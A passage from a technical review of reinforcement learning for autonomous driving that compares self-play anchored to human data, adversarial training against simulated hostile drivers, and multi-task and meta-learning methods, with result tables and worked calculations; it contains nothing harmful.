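The researchers tested the policies in log replay on 10,000 scenes kept out of training. They compared the policies with a version of SMART (the imitation model of recorded traffic) that had extra training in simulation. A run counts as successful if the car reaches its destination without colliding or leaving the road. Results are percentages.

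| Policy | Human data | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | none | 2.1 | 2.7 | 0.6 | 96.7 |
| Anchored self-play | 10 minutes | 1.4 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 94.1 |
| Anchored self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 96.8 |
| Anchored self-play | 3 hours | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 97.3 |
| Anchored self-play | 30 hours | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 97.6 |
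| SMART | 52 days | 1.6 | 4.4 | 1.1 | 65.4 |

Anchored self-play with 30 minutes of human data had a third of the at-fault collision rate of plain self-play and less than half that of SMART. More human data made no clear difference to that rate. When SMART was trained on only 30 minutes of data, it caused collisions in 12.5 per cent of scenes, so the low rate for anchored self-play depends on the 63 years of simulated driving it was also trained on.

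The improvement looks smaller in the other columns. The share of successful runs hardly changed when 30 minutes of human data were added. The anchored policy left the road more than twice as often, and collisions in which it was not at fault rose from 0.6 to 1.3 per cent. Part of that rise may come from the test, because the anchored policies drove more slowly, taking 64 time steps on average to finish a scene instead of 38, and a replayed car cannot brake behind a slower vehicle. The test is less likely to explain why the anchored policy left the road more often.

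The collisions that remained were milder. The change in speed at impact exceeded 15 miles per hour in 23 per cent of the plain self-play policy's at-fault collisions, compared with 2 per cent for an anchored policy. Anchored policies also kept longer following distances, avoided cutting in and yielded at junctions. Slower driving and longer gaps give a car more time to respond to any surprise, including ones that no recording contains, so it is difficult to say how much of the improvement comes from learning human conventions and how much from slowing down. Comparing the anchored policy with a self-play policy that has an ordinary speed penalty would help to separate the two.

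A further experiment suggests caution in using log replay to measure compatibility with people. Policies trained directly in replayed traffic, with no self-play, had the lowest at-fault rate of all in replay, 0.2 to 0.3 per cent, but did worse among copies of themselves, at 0.8 to 1.2 per cent.

### A larger human reference

*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) had already combined self-play with a much larger anchor, a SMART-style model trained on recorded traffic. The anchor takes the whole scene as input, while each car in training receives only its surroundings. The policy gets an added reward for actions to which the anchor assigns high probability, and a KL penalty keeps its action probabilities close to the anchor's.

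SPACER was designed to produce realistic traffic for testing other planners, so it is judged mainly on how closely it resembles human driving. On the Waymo benchmark for simulated road users, plain self-play scored 0.710, SPACER 0.741 and the best imitation model 0.766. SPACER ran about ten times faster than the imitation models. In the main experiment, pedestrians and cyclists followed their recorded movements during training. Cornelisse and colleagues object that this makes it impossible to tell whether the policy learned a behaviour from the anchor or from the recorded people. In their own self-play, a copy of the policy controls every road user.

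Driving more like a person also does not necessarily mean driving more safely. In tests by Cornelisse and colleagues, SMART scored highest for realism, at 0.755 against 0.725 for the policy with 30 minutes of data, but it caused more than twice as many collisions.

The two methods also use the KL divergence in opposite directions, which could matter in an emergency. Cornelisse and colleagues use $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau \,\|\, \pi)$, which is large when the policy rarely takes an action that the anchor often takes. Chang and colleagues use $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$, which is large when the policy takes an action that the anchor almost never takes. Suppose a car needs to swerve hard and the policy gives swerving a probability of 0.5. If the anchor gives it a probability of one in a thousand, the two penalties are about 0.7 and 2.8. If the anchor gives it one in a million, the first is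 still about 0.7, but the second rises to 6.2. Hard swerves are rare in recorded driving, so the second form discourages them more. The practical effect depends on how heavily the designers weight this penalty relative to the penalty for a collision.

### Behaviour that both remedies miss

Every driver produced by reward conditioning tries to maximise its own weighted mix of rewards, and is usually good at it. A reckless one accepts more risk to save time. A drunk driver may value his life as much as anyone, but he notices things late and steers badly. No mixture of rewards for arriving, staying in lane and avoiding collisions is likely to make a car weave as he does. In principle some reward makes any behaviour optimal, so a designer could reward weaving directly, but would have to think of it first.

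GigaFlow's designers evidently saw this gap, because they added two kinds of erratic driver by hand. Up to 5 per cent of agents occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent brake sharply at random moments. The fault is hidden from the affected agents, so their earlier behaviour gives other drivers no warning. The researchers left these agents' experience out of the training data, so the policy learned to deal with inattentive drivers without learning to drive inattentively itself. This is a sensible way to represent distraction, but it covers only those two faults. It does not include drivers who press the wrong pedal or drift across the line while falling asleep.

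Real people do all these things, but so rarely that recordings of human driving may contain few examples. At 50 km/h, thirty minutes of driving covers 25 kilometres, and 52 days covers about 62,000. At one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres, even the larger sample would on average contain less than a tenth of a crash, unless someone had selected it for danger. Cornelisse and colleagues also built their anchor only from the paths of Waymo's own recording cars, because these were usually of the highest quality. A policy can learn from such an anchor how competent drivers usually behave, but very little about how the worst drivers behave.

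The anchored policies had an at-fault rate of between 2.1 and 2.8 per cent in the 200 hardest interactive scenes, compared with 0.7 per cent in ordinary scenes. They still outperformed plain self-play and SMART, and some of the collisions involved replayed cars that cut in too abruptly for anyone to avoid.

*TerraZero* (2026) criticises an earlier human-anchored system because imitation ties a policy to recorded behaviour, whereas self-play could explore beyond it. Recordings also come from particular places. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) avoids the need for local recordings by running self-play on a map of the new city. However, the map does not show how local drivers behave, such as how small a gap they will pull into.

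Training can use both varied traffic and human data. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues suggest combining self-play with imitation, and Sisask and colleagues propose it for behaviour that is hard to specify in a reward, such as yielding at a stop line. But in self-play, one network drives both the ego vehicle and its traffic, so an anchor to human data that makes the ego vehicle more considerate also removes inconsiderate drivers from its training. Reward conditioning might avoid this, because designers could apply the anchor only to cars with ordinary reward weights and leave the rest free to drive badly.

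## Does training against hostile drivers help?

Reward conditioning produces some reckless drivers, but it draws their reward weights at random, so they find the policy's weak points only by chance. Adversarial training searches for those weak points by giving a second learner, the *adversary*, control of one or more of the other road users. The adversary learns to make the ego policy fail while the ego policy learns to handle the adversary's behaviour. Gleave and colleagues trained opponents for their simulated robots in much the same way, but kept the policy under attack fixed.

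### The max-min objective

Let $\theta$ be the weights of the ego policy and $\psi$ the weights of the adversary. Because other road users are part of the transition function, the adversary changes what happens after each of the ego vehicle's actions. The objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\;\min_{\psi \in \Psi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta,\psi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\right].$$

The inner part finds the hostile behaviour that gives a policy its lowest return, and the outer part finds the policy whose lowest return is highest. The simplest way to build an adversary is to train the surrounding cars by RL with a hostile reward, as *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does on a simulated highway.

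The set of behaviours open to the adversary, $\Psi$, is difficult to choose. If it includes everything a car can physically do, the adversary can ram the ego vehicle, and no policy can prevent that. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Attacks to Curricula* that a policy learns nothing useful from such crashes, because RL compares the returns of different actions, and these don't differ if braking, swerving and accelerating all end in the same crash. The policy may also become too cautious, as Bouton and colleagues' merging policy did when it learned to stand still on the ramp. Designers therefore try to limit the adversary to behaviour that is physically possible, plausible for a real driver, and avoidable.

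### One round of training

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) introduced ADV-0, a method that alternates between training the adversary and training the ego policy. Each round begins with a recorded traffic scene. A network trained on recorded driving generates several possible paths for another vehicle. Simulating every path would take too long, so the algorithm estimates the ego policy's return for each one by comparing it with the routes the ego vehicle took in its latest attempts at the scene.

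The algorithm then pairs the paths and adjusts the network to make the more harmful path in each pair more likely. Next, it holds the network fixed, samples a path for the hostile vehicle, favouring harmful ones, and trains the ego policy in the resulting scene with ordinary RL. In the next round, the adversary adapts to the improved policy.

The estimate ignores how the ego vehicle would react to a new path. The researchers checked it against 12,800 full simulations in which the ego vehicle could react, and it ordered 80 per cent of pairs correctly.

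A penalty keeps the adversary close to the original model of recorded traffic. If that model gives a path $y$ the probability $P_0(y)$, and the ego policy's return is $J(y)$ when the other vehicle follows that path, the ideal adversary chooses $y$ with probability

$$P^*(y) \propto P_0(y)\,e^{-J(y)/\tau}.$$

The lower the temperature $\tau$, the more strongly the adversary favours harm over plausibility. Suppose a vehicle stays in its lane with probability 0.99, which gives the ego policy a return of 50, and cuts in dangerously with probability 0.01, which gives a return of 0. The adversary cuts in 60 per cent of the time at $\tau = 10$, but less than 3 per cent at $\tau = 50$. In ADV-0's experiments, an intermediate temperature worked best. When the algorithm nearly always picked the most harmful path, the policy learned less, probably because the attacks overwhelmed it early in training.

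This addresses the rarity that Liu and Feng described, because behaviour that makes up 1 per cent of traffic can make up most of the training. But if $P_0(y)$ is zero, $P^*(y)$ is also zero, no matter how harmful the path, so an adversary limited in this way can't produce behaviour that the traffic model rules out.

The same limitation affects ADV-0's theoretical guarantee. Let $D$ be the average KL divergence between the adversary and the traffic model, and $V_{\max}$ the largest possible return. The theorem states that

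$$J_{\text{real}} \;\ge\; J_{\text{adv}} - \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma\,V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{D}.$$

The proof assumes that real traffic stays close to the traffic model, which is doubtful when people behave unexpectedly. The bound is also very loose. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and a divergence of 0.01, the amount subtracted is 2.7 times the largest possible return, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

### Making the danger avoidable

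Plausible behaviour by other drivers can still make a collision unavoidable. For example, someone may change lanes without looking when the driver alongside has no room to move away. Mei and colleagues call a scene solvable if at least one policy could get through it safely. Since they cannot try every policy, they test each scene with a rule-based driver that knows in advance where the other vehicles will go. They count the scene as solvable if this driver avoids a collision and completes at least 85 per cent of the route.

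Mei and colleagues used the results to retrain a network that generates hostile paths, making solvable paths more likely. The number of unsolvable scenes fell from 606, about 4 per cent of the total, to 20. The scenes stayed about as dangerous, with an average minimum time to collision of 0.58 seconds before and after retraining.

The test is generous, because a driver who knows the future can dodge a cut-in that a car relying on sensors could not anticipate. The method, called AlignADV, still needs some check, because it trains most often on the scenes that the policy is least likely to survive and would otherwise tend to favour scenes that no driver could survive. Mei and colleagues report that AlignADV needed up to 40.6 per cent fewer training steps than the methods they compared it with, and that it reduced collisions in both normal and hostile traffic.

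### Should the adversary aim only for crashes?

In the max-min objective, the adversary tries to reduce the ego vehicle's whole reward, which usually covers speed and comfort as well as safety. Fan, Wei and colleagues argue in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) that such an adversary may just make the journey slow or uncomfortable. For example, if a crash lowers the reward by 50 and a delay lowers it by 5, an adversary that can always cause a delay will attempt a crash instead only if the attempt has more than a one in ten chance of success. Fan and colleagues therefore reward their adversary only for collisions. ADV-0's designers defend using the full reward because an adversary rewarded only for collisions would miss other failures, such as leaving the road or stalling at a junction.

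Fan and colleagues use an adversary that corrupts the ego vehicle's measurements of the surrounding cars but does not change how those cars drive. They report a success rate at least 27.9 per cent higher than that of earlier methods, but because this result concerns resistance to false sensor data, it is not evidence about hostile drivers.

The training method also relies on this difference. It constrains the policy to act similarly on true and corrupted measurements, which makes sense when the real situation has not changed. When a driver actually swerves towards the car, the policy usually needs to act differently.

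### Timid driving and narrow lessons

Critics of adversarial training worry that a policy trained among hostile drivers will become too timid for ordinary traffic. It might also learn to handle only the adversary it trained against. This happened to the Go programs that Tseng and colleagues defended, which lost to newly trained opponents. To answer both criticisms, researchers need to test the policy in ordinary traffic and against adversaries it did not train with.

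ADV-0 reports both tests. It compares its method with log replay, with hand-written hostile manoeuvres ("heuristic" in the table), and with CAT, an earlier method that selects paths by their estimated probability of collision. It also tests every policy against SAGE, another generator of hostile traffic, which no policy had trained with. The table shows the percentage of test runs that ended in a crash, averaged over six RL algorithms with five training runs each.

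| Training traffic | Tested in log replay | Against ADV-0 | Against CAT | Against SAGE | Against heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 20.9 | 37.4 | 36.8 | 33.9 | 31.0 |
| Heuristic | 20.1 | 33.1 | 31.1 | 31.2 | 27.9 |
| CAT | 18.3 | 33.2 | 31.3 | 30.7 | 26.1 |
| ADV-0 | 15.9 | 28.9 | 27.1 | 26.3 | 21.7 |

Training with ADV-0 did not make the policies overly cautious by this measure. In log replay they completed 74.2 per cent of the route on average, compared with 69.2 per cent for policies trained in log replay. They also generalised to other attackers, crashing less often against CAT and the heuristic attacker than policies trained against those attackers did.

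However, these policies were weak. Even the best group crashed in about one in six ordinary scenes, while Cornelisse and colleagues' self-play policies had collisions in only a few per cent of scenes in their own log-replay test. A better policy might gain less from the same training. The unfamiliar adversaries, like the familiar one, also sent a nearby vehicle into conflict with the ego vehicle, so success against them is little evidence that a policy can handle a pedestrian who turns back halfway across the road.

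The researchers also tested the policies on recorded scenes that no adversary had designed, chosen for features such as very short times to collision, hard braking or unusual paths. When the surrounding traffic could react, policies trained with ADV-0 had near misses in 63 per cent of these scenes, compared with 83 per cent for CAT and 90 per cent for log replay. This result is the most relevant to real roads because the danger came from what people had done, although the near-miss rate was still high.

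### A stronger planner and two attackers

*World Models as Adversaries* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2026) starts with a better driver, an existing learned planner called Plan-R1. A single network drives all the surrounding traffic, and a label sets whether each vehicle drives normally or attacks. At most two vehicles can attack at once, and the second joins only when the method predicts that it will do additional harm. To measure an attacker's contribution, the researchers rerun the scene with that vehicle driving normally and see how much better the ego vehicle does.

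Nie and colleagues then freeze the attackers and train the planner against them, penalizing it for driving worse in normal traffic than the original planner did. ADV-0 argues that a fixed adversary cannot keep up with a policy's changing weaknesses. But when Nie and colleagues trained the planner and attackers together, one of three runs failed, and the computation more than doubled.

An experiment without the penalty suggests that the worry about ordinary driving is justified. On nuPlan's random scenes with reactive traffic, the original planner scored 90.0 and the fully trained one 90.7. Without the penalty, the trained planner scored 88.6 and had a worse collision record than with it.

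The fully trained planner also improved from 77.5 to 80.1 on nuPlan's hard scenes in log replay, and from 34.9 to 40.7 on a set of unusual scenes from interPlan, where the rule-based PDM scored 45.9. The trained planner seems to have become somewhat more cautious. In a version of the hard scenes with learned traffic and no attackers, its collision score rose from 89.2 to 93.4, but its progress score fell from 87.9 to 83.6.

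When the attackers were active in that test, the trained planner had the highest score of the seven planners compared. However, its score fell by 3.1 points, which was less than Plan-R1's drop of 4.2 but slightly more than the drops of the other five, which had never trained against these attackers. Nie and colleagues' main results do not include a test of the trained planner against another method's adversary, so they leave open how much of the improvement would carry over to a different kind of attack.

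The ADV-0, AlignADV and two-attacker studies are not independent confirmations of one another either, because Jian Sun and Wei Ma worked on all three.

### Retrying failures instead of inventing an opponent

In *CounterPlay*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) improve a self-play policy without an adversary. They start with a reward-conditioned policy and look for tasks that it fails. For each failure, the algorithm rewinds the simulation to the last point before the policy's running estimate of future reward had fallen more than halfway towards its value at the failure.

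From there, the policy tries again in five styles, from cautious to aggressive, while the other cars react. The algorithm accepts a retry only if the ego vehicle reaches its destination safely and the retry does not make any other vehicle crash or leave the road, or do so earlier. It then repeats the successful retry with new random choices to check that the success was not luck. Finally, it trains the policy to drive that way in its normal style.

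Wei and colleagues tested the resulting policy on BehaviorBench, which includes IDM, SMART and log-replay traffic that the training did not use. CounterPlay raised the average score in interactive scenes from 58.5 to 66.6, while the same amount of additional self-play raised it only to 58.7. CounterPlay scored highest in all eight kinds of traffic, with some of its largest gains in the three that differed most from self-play.

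Most of this improvement came from making the policy less hesitant. The original policy ran out of time in 23.1 per cent of runs and caused a collision in only 3.8 per cent. CounterPlay turned 46 per cent of the timeouts into safe arrivals, compared with 5 per cent for continued self-play. An adversary that looks only for crashes would be unlikely to expose this weakness.

Teaching the policy to drive aggressively achieved almost the same score, 65.4, but raised its at-fault collision rate to 4.5 per cent. CounterPlay reduced the rate to 2.6 per cent and continued self-play reduced it to 2.2 per cent. CounterPlay's advantage over continued self-play was that it completed more journeys.

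Wei and colleagues did not compare CounterPlay with ADV-0 or the two-attacker method, nor did they test it against drivers trained to cause failures. CounterPlay learns only from failures that occur in self-play, so it gets no practice with behaviour that copies of the policy never show.

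## What do multi-task training and meta-learning offer?

Training in varied or hostile traffic changes the drivers around a policy but usually not the policy's own task. Multi-task training trains one policy on several tasks, such as turning left and turning right, in the hope that practising one will help with another. Meta-learning prepares a policy to learn a new task from little experience. Both could help with unexpected behaviour if the tasks differed in how other people behave, but in most driving research they differ in other ways.

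Multi-task training looks for the network weights $\theta$ with the highest average return over a distribution of tasks $p(\mathcal{T})$:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{T}\sim p(\mathcal{T})}\left[J_{\mathcal{T}}(\theta)\right],$$

where $J_{\mathcal{T}}(\theta)$ is the policy's expected discounted return in task $\mathcal{T}$. Formally, a task is a complete decision problem with its own states, actions, reward and transition function, and tasks can differ in any of these. A left turn and a right turn have different destinations. Two junctions have different geometry, and rush hour has more cars than the middle of the night. A city of patient drivers and a city of pushy ones may differ only in the part of the transition function that describes other road users.

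A task is therefore much the same as a context in the contextual Markov decision process. In practice, though, designers often give the policy a label for its task. For example, a car's route shows that it has to turn left, but the policy gets no label for whether the approaching driver will yield.

### Manoeuvres, junctions and traffic volumes

*Multi-task Safe Reinforcement Learning for Navigating Intersections in Dense Traffic* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2022) trains one policy to turn left, turn right and go straight on at a junction without traffic lights. The policy chooses only the car's target speed, up to 9 m/s, and the simulator steers. Its input describes the ego vehicle and the five nearest cars, and includes a code for the manoeuvre. An attention mechanism weights each car so that the policy can focus on those it has to interact with. A safety layer estimates how the chosen action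 will affect the time to collision and, if necessary, makes the smallest change to the action that should keep the car safe.

This policy, a single network, did almost as well on both turns as policies trained on only one. In 1,000 test runs, it completed 97.1 per cent of left turns, compared with 98.3 per cent for a policy trained only to turn left. It completed 99.5 per cent of right turns, compared with 99.4 per cent for a policy trained only to turn right. The right turn was an easy test, however, because the other cars usually gave way. A policy that chose its actions at random completed 91.2 per cent of right turns but only 52.4 per cent of left turns.

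All the other cars in those runs followed the IDM. In a second simulator, CARLA, Liu and colleagues also changed how the other drivers behaved. During training, they gradually raised the probability that a car would ignore the ego vehicle from 50 to 100 per cent, and in the test every car ignored it. The multi-task policy succeeded in 91.2 per cent of runs and the left-turn specialist in 89.6 per cent. But a random policy also did much better in the multi-task test than in the specialist's (63.1 against 37.5 per cent), which suggests that the multi-task test was easier, so the results don't show that learning several manoeuvres helped. The policy had also trained among cars that ignored it, so the drivers' behaviour in the test was not new to it.

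In *Increasing the Efficiency of Policy Learning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Kargar and Kyrki (2021) use "multi-task" in another sense, to describe the network that prepares the policy's input. The policy itself has only one driving task. The network compresses an overhead image of the scene into 20 numbers and is trained to use them for three tasks, which are reconstructing the scene, predicting the ego vehicle's path and predicting where the other vehicles will go in the next two seconds. The policy receives the 20 numbers and a hazard signal based on how the predicted paths compare with the planned route.

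Kargar and Kyrki trained the policy at a five-way junction and tested it at a four-way junction without further training. With 100 cars in the simulated town, its success rate fell from 75.7 to 56 per cent and its crash rate rose from 22.4 to 33 per cent. A simpler version, whose network was trained only to redraw the scene, did worse at both junctions, but its success rate fell by less, from 59.4 to 45 per cent. The extra predictions improved the policy without making it less sensitive to the change of junction. The car sometimes did not move at the new junction, and the researchers thought this might be because the picture was unlike those in training.

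*Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Autonomy Intersections* (Yan and Wu, 2021) defines its tasks by traffic volume. Yan and Wu trained a policy on 16 combinations of traffic flow, ranging from 400 to 1,000 vehicles per hour in each lane, and each update used experience from all 16. The policy controls some of the cars at junctions without signals. It is rewarded for every vehicle that gets through and penalised for collisions. After training on a network with two junctions, it moved more traffic through a grid of nine than the baseline signal and priority schemes did. The remaining cars followed the IDM with some random noise, and none of them turned, so the tasks differed in traffic volume but not in drivers' habits.

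More recent tests also focus on new roads. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reserves one T-junction and two four-way junctions for testing. The traffic also varies, but in the vehicles' shape, speed and position within the lane. *Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios via Coupled Model Predictive Control* (2026) tests policies trained at junctions on a motorway merge, without retraining. The policy trained by RL alone drove off the road within the first few steps of every run, so its failure is not evidence of how it would have negotiated with the other drivers. In 2025, Li and colleagues judged that researchers had not yet applied such generalisation methods well to motion planning for automated cars.

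These studies show that one network can handle several manoeuvres or traffic volumes and that some of its skill carries over to new roads. A test of unexpected behaviour would keep the manoeuvre and road the same and change only the people. Success on new roads is a poor substitute for this test because a policy can cope with new surroundings and still do worse with a new partner, as in the foraging game.

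### Why tasks interfere, and why averages hide rare ones

Learning several tasks at once can make a policy worse at some of them. At each update, the training algorithm changes the weights in the direction that most improves average performance. If $J$ is the average return and $J_k$ the return in task $k$, the two conflict when

$$\langle \nabla J(\theta),\, \nabla J_k(\theta)\rangle < 0 .$$

A small step that raises the average then lowers performance in task $k$.

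Interference between tasks can greatly reduce performance. In *T3S*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm on ten tasks, such as opening a door and closing a window. Their method gives each task its own mask over the network's shared features and practises more on tasks with low success or slow progress. It succeeded 95 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for a plain shared network. With 50 tasks, the success rates were 65 per cent for their method and 26 per cent for the plain network. Other methods alter the gradients themselves. For example, PCGrad projects conflicting gradients to reduce interference, although *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) notes that it lacks a theoretical guarantee of convergence.

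Tasks seem to conflict more often in some fields than in others. *Fantastic Multi-Task Gradient Updates and How to Find Them In a Cone* (2025) describes conflicts as especially common in RL because of its randomness. *PiKE* (2025) reports that they are rare in large language model training. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) finds that language models show less interference between tasks when trained with RL than when they learn from worked examples.

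In driving, Liu and colleagues' results suggest that multi-task training reduces performance only slightly. Without attention or the safety layer, their multi-task policy completed 90.9 per cent of left turns and the specialist policy 92.4 per cent. Three manoeuvres at one junction may be too similar to interfere much with each other. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-based Cooperative Autonomous Driving in Smart Intersections* (2025) avoids interference by using separate policy networks for turning left, going straight and turning right.

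Separate networks work for manoeuvres because the car knows which one it is performing, but they don't work for driver types, which are hidden from it. In a merge, training with drivers who yield pushes the policy towards going, and training with drivers who don't yield pushes it towards waiting. If the two kinds of driver look the same when the policy has to decide, no mask or gradient adjustment can make one action right for both, so the policy needs more information about the driver.

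The average also gives rare tasks little weight. Suppose 99 tasks in 100 involve ordinary drivers and the other involves drivers who never make room. A policy that always succeeds with ordinary drivers and always fails with the others has an average success rate of 99 per cent. A more careful policy that succeeds 98.5 per cent of the time with both kinds of driver has a lower average, so training on success alone favours the policy that always fails with the unhelpful drivers.

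A scheduler like the one in T3S would detect the failures and train the policy on that task more often, but only if a designer has already made those drivers a separate task and measures success on it separately. It could also waste training on tasks that no policy can solve, much as an unrestricted adversary does when it creates unavoidable crashes.

### Training for performance after adaptation

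Instead of looking for one policy that does well everywhere, meta-learning looks for a policy that improves quickly in each new task. The best-known method is model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML. The policy drives in task $i$ with its starting weights $\theta$, and one gradient step on the results gives adapted weights $\phi_i$. The policy then drives again with the adapted weights, and the algorithm adjusts $\theta$ to improve those second results:

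$$\phi_i = \theta + \alpha\,\nabla_\theta J_i(\theta), \qquad \max_\theta \sum_i J_i(\phi_i),$$

where $\alpha$ is the size of the step. How well the policy drives with $\theta$ itself does not count.

Training a driving policy to adapt quickly can make it perform much worse on its first attempt. In a toy example, a policy has a single adjustable number $\theta$ and two tasks, whose losses are $(\theta-1)^2$ and $4(\theta+1)^2$. Ordinary multi-task training minimises the sum of the losses and gives $\theta = -0.6$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, MAML gives $\theta = 0.6$. One gradient step removes 80 per cent of the error in the steeper task but only 20 per cent in the other, so MAML starts closer to the task that is slower to learn. After one step, MAML's total loss is 0.51, compared with 1.66 for multi-task training. Before the step, however, its loss is 10.4, compared with 3.2.

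In *Meta Reinforcement Learning-Based Lane Change Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2020) applied MAML to changing lanes before a motorway exit. They trained in light to moderate traffic and tested in heavy traffic, with IDM drivers in both. Their comparison policy trained on a mixture of the same tasks, as in ordinary multi-task training. The two policies had similar collision rates before adapting. After five gradient steps in heavy traffic, the MAML policy collided in 2 per cent of runs and the comparison policy in 20 per cent. After 20 steps, the rates were 0 and 14 per cent. The comparison is fair and MAML's advantage is clear, but the test differed from training only in the number of cars.

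PEARL, another meta-learning method, adapts to a new task without changing the network's weights. A second network, the encoder, reads a record of recent situations, actions, outcomes and rewards, and infers a hidden variable $z$ that summarises the task. The policy takes $z$ as an extra input. Because the record includes what happened after each action, $z$ can reflect how other drivers respond.

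*Quick Learner Automated Vehicle Adapting its Roadmanship to Varying Traffic Cultures* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2021) compared MAML and PEARL on a simulated highway where other drivers' behaviour varied. In one setting, each task had a different mix of aggressive, normal and conservative drivers, who differed in how much they considered others when changing lanes. In the other, up to three cars were attackers trained to exploit a driving policy's weaknesses. The table gives the percentage of drives that ended in a crash after different numbers of practice drives in the new traffic.

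| Practice drives | MAML, driver mixes | PEARL, driver mixes | MAML, attackers | PEARL, attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.4 | 60.3 | 19.4 | 59.1 |
| 1 | 32.6 | 26.7 | 22.5 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 36.7 | 18.1 | 24.9 | 0.099 |
| 5 | 32.2 | 10.5 | 31.4 | 0.015 |
| 10 | 31.8 | 5.2 | 36.9 | 0.0062 |

PEARL learned a lot from a few drives. MAML improved only at first in the mixed-driver setting and got steadily worse in the attacker setting. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to too little exploration during adaptation. The crash rates in the two settings are not directly comparable because only the attacker setting had a short-range safety check.

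The row for zero practice drives is the most relevant to a first encounter. A fixed policy trained in a single environment crashed in 17.8 per cent of drives with attackers, while PEARL crashed in 59.1 per cent before it adapted. PEARL did better than the fixed policy only after a practice drive.

Zhang and colleagues did not include a fixed policy trained on all the mixes, so their results don't show how much of PEARL's eventual advantage required adaptation. In a different simulated task, *Driving in Dense Traffic with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that one fixed policy completed 90 per cent of lane changes among cooperative drivers, 87 per cent among aggressive drivers and 90.5 per cent among a mixture. Adaptation adds little if a single policy does almost equally well with every driver type.

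### Nine vehicles in a forced merge

*Meta-Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast Adaptation of Interactive Policies* (Yan, Vamvoudakis and Liu, 2026) extends MAML to traffic in which every vehicle learns. The ego vehicle must merge from a ramp into a single lane that already holds eight other vehicles, four ahead and four behind. Each vehicle controls its acceleration and loses reward for departing from 15 m/s, for accelerating or braking, and for getting too close to a conflict with another vehicle. A task is a list of eight weights, one for each of the other drivers, that set how much keeping speed counts in that driver's reward. The paper calls a driver with a high weight aggressive.

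When all the vehicles are learning, each one's improvement can disrupt what the others have learned, and the process may never settle. To prevent this, Yan and colleagues chose rewards that make the merge a *potential game*. Such a game has a function $\Phi$, the same function for all vehicles. If one vehicle changes its network weights while the others keep theirs, $\Phi$ changes by exactly as much as that vehicle's own return.

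When each vehicle follows the gradient of its own return, the group follows the gradient of $\Phi$, so MAML can treat the nine vehicles as one learner with $\Phi$ as its return. Training lasted 1,500 rounds, each with 16 mixes of drivers and 30-second simulated runs.

Yan and colleagues closely examined three mixes, which differed in the four vehicles behind the ego vehicle. When the first two were aggressive and the next two conservative, the ego vehicle let the aggressive pair pass and merged into the gap that opened behind them. With three aggressive drivers, it let all three pass, and with four, it merged behind the last one. The meta-learned policy needed about ten gradient steps to match an *oracle*, a policy already at equilibrium for that mix. It also adapted faster than a pretrained policy that had reached equilibrium in a different mix.

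The researchers then ran 5,000 tests, with 100 starting positions in each of 50 random mixes:

| | Oracle | Meta-learned, adapted | Pretrained, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a collision | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Average closest distance between vehicles (m) | 14.95 | 14.98 | 13.18 |
| Average speed of the ego vehicle (m/s) | 11.8 | 12.2 | 11.5 |

The six collisions in 5,000 runs (0.12 per cent) may all have come from one or two of the mixes, so the difference in collisions is only weak evidence. The pretrained policy was also a weaker baseline than the one in Ye and colleagues' study, because it had learned from only one mix. A policy trained on many mixes without meta-learning might have come much closer to the meta-learned policy's results.

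The aggressive drivers were also fairly ordinary. Their reward put more weight on speed, but it still penalized near-collisions. They had access to every vehicle's position and speed, and they had the same preferred speed as everyone else, 15 m/s. The experiment shows adaptation to new combinations of a known trait, but it doesn't include a driver who is distracted or who blocks the merge out of spite.

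### Adapting to someone met once

All three methods need practice in the new traffic, which an encounter on the road seldom allows. If each of Yan and colleagues' gradient steps uses one 30-second run, ten steps take five minutes of merging repeatedly with the same eight drivers, whereas a real merge happens only once. PEARL can learn from a single drive, but in Zhang and colleagues' tests the policy was crashing about 60 per cent of the time when it made that drive.

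Practice makes more sense for habits that last. Drivers in one city may leave smaller gaps than drivers in another, and their behaviour may change with the time of day or the weather. A company could collect data on such habits using a cautious policy or a human driver, and adapt its cars before they carry passengers. However, a policy adapted to polite traffic may rely more on other drivers being polite, which would make the occasional reckless driver more dangerous.

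A car could also rehearse a merge in an onboard simulator, where ten runs might take very little time. This would remove the need for repeated real encounters, but Yan and colleagues' method would then require the other drivers' rewards, because it uses the gradient of $\Phi$, which contains all eight of the drivers' weights. The simulator supplies these weights in the experiment, but a car on a ramp would have to estimate them from a few seconds of driving. Ye and colleagues' method and PEARL don't require them, because they learn from the results of the ego vehicle's own actions.

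Even with the right weights, adaptation in training might not match what happens on the road. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, the other eight vehicles also adapt over the ten gradient steps, and all nine use the same network. The test therefore measures how quickly a group of learners settles on behaviour that suits the whole group. Real drivers will not adapt in this way while the ego vehicle is on the ramp. They may adapt over months, and Yan and Wu expected people to drive differently around cars controlled by a policy like theirs, but people may not change in the same direction as the simulated drivers.

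## Can a policy work out during an encounter how a person will behave?

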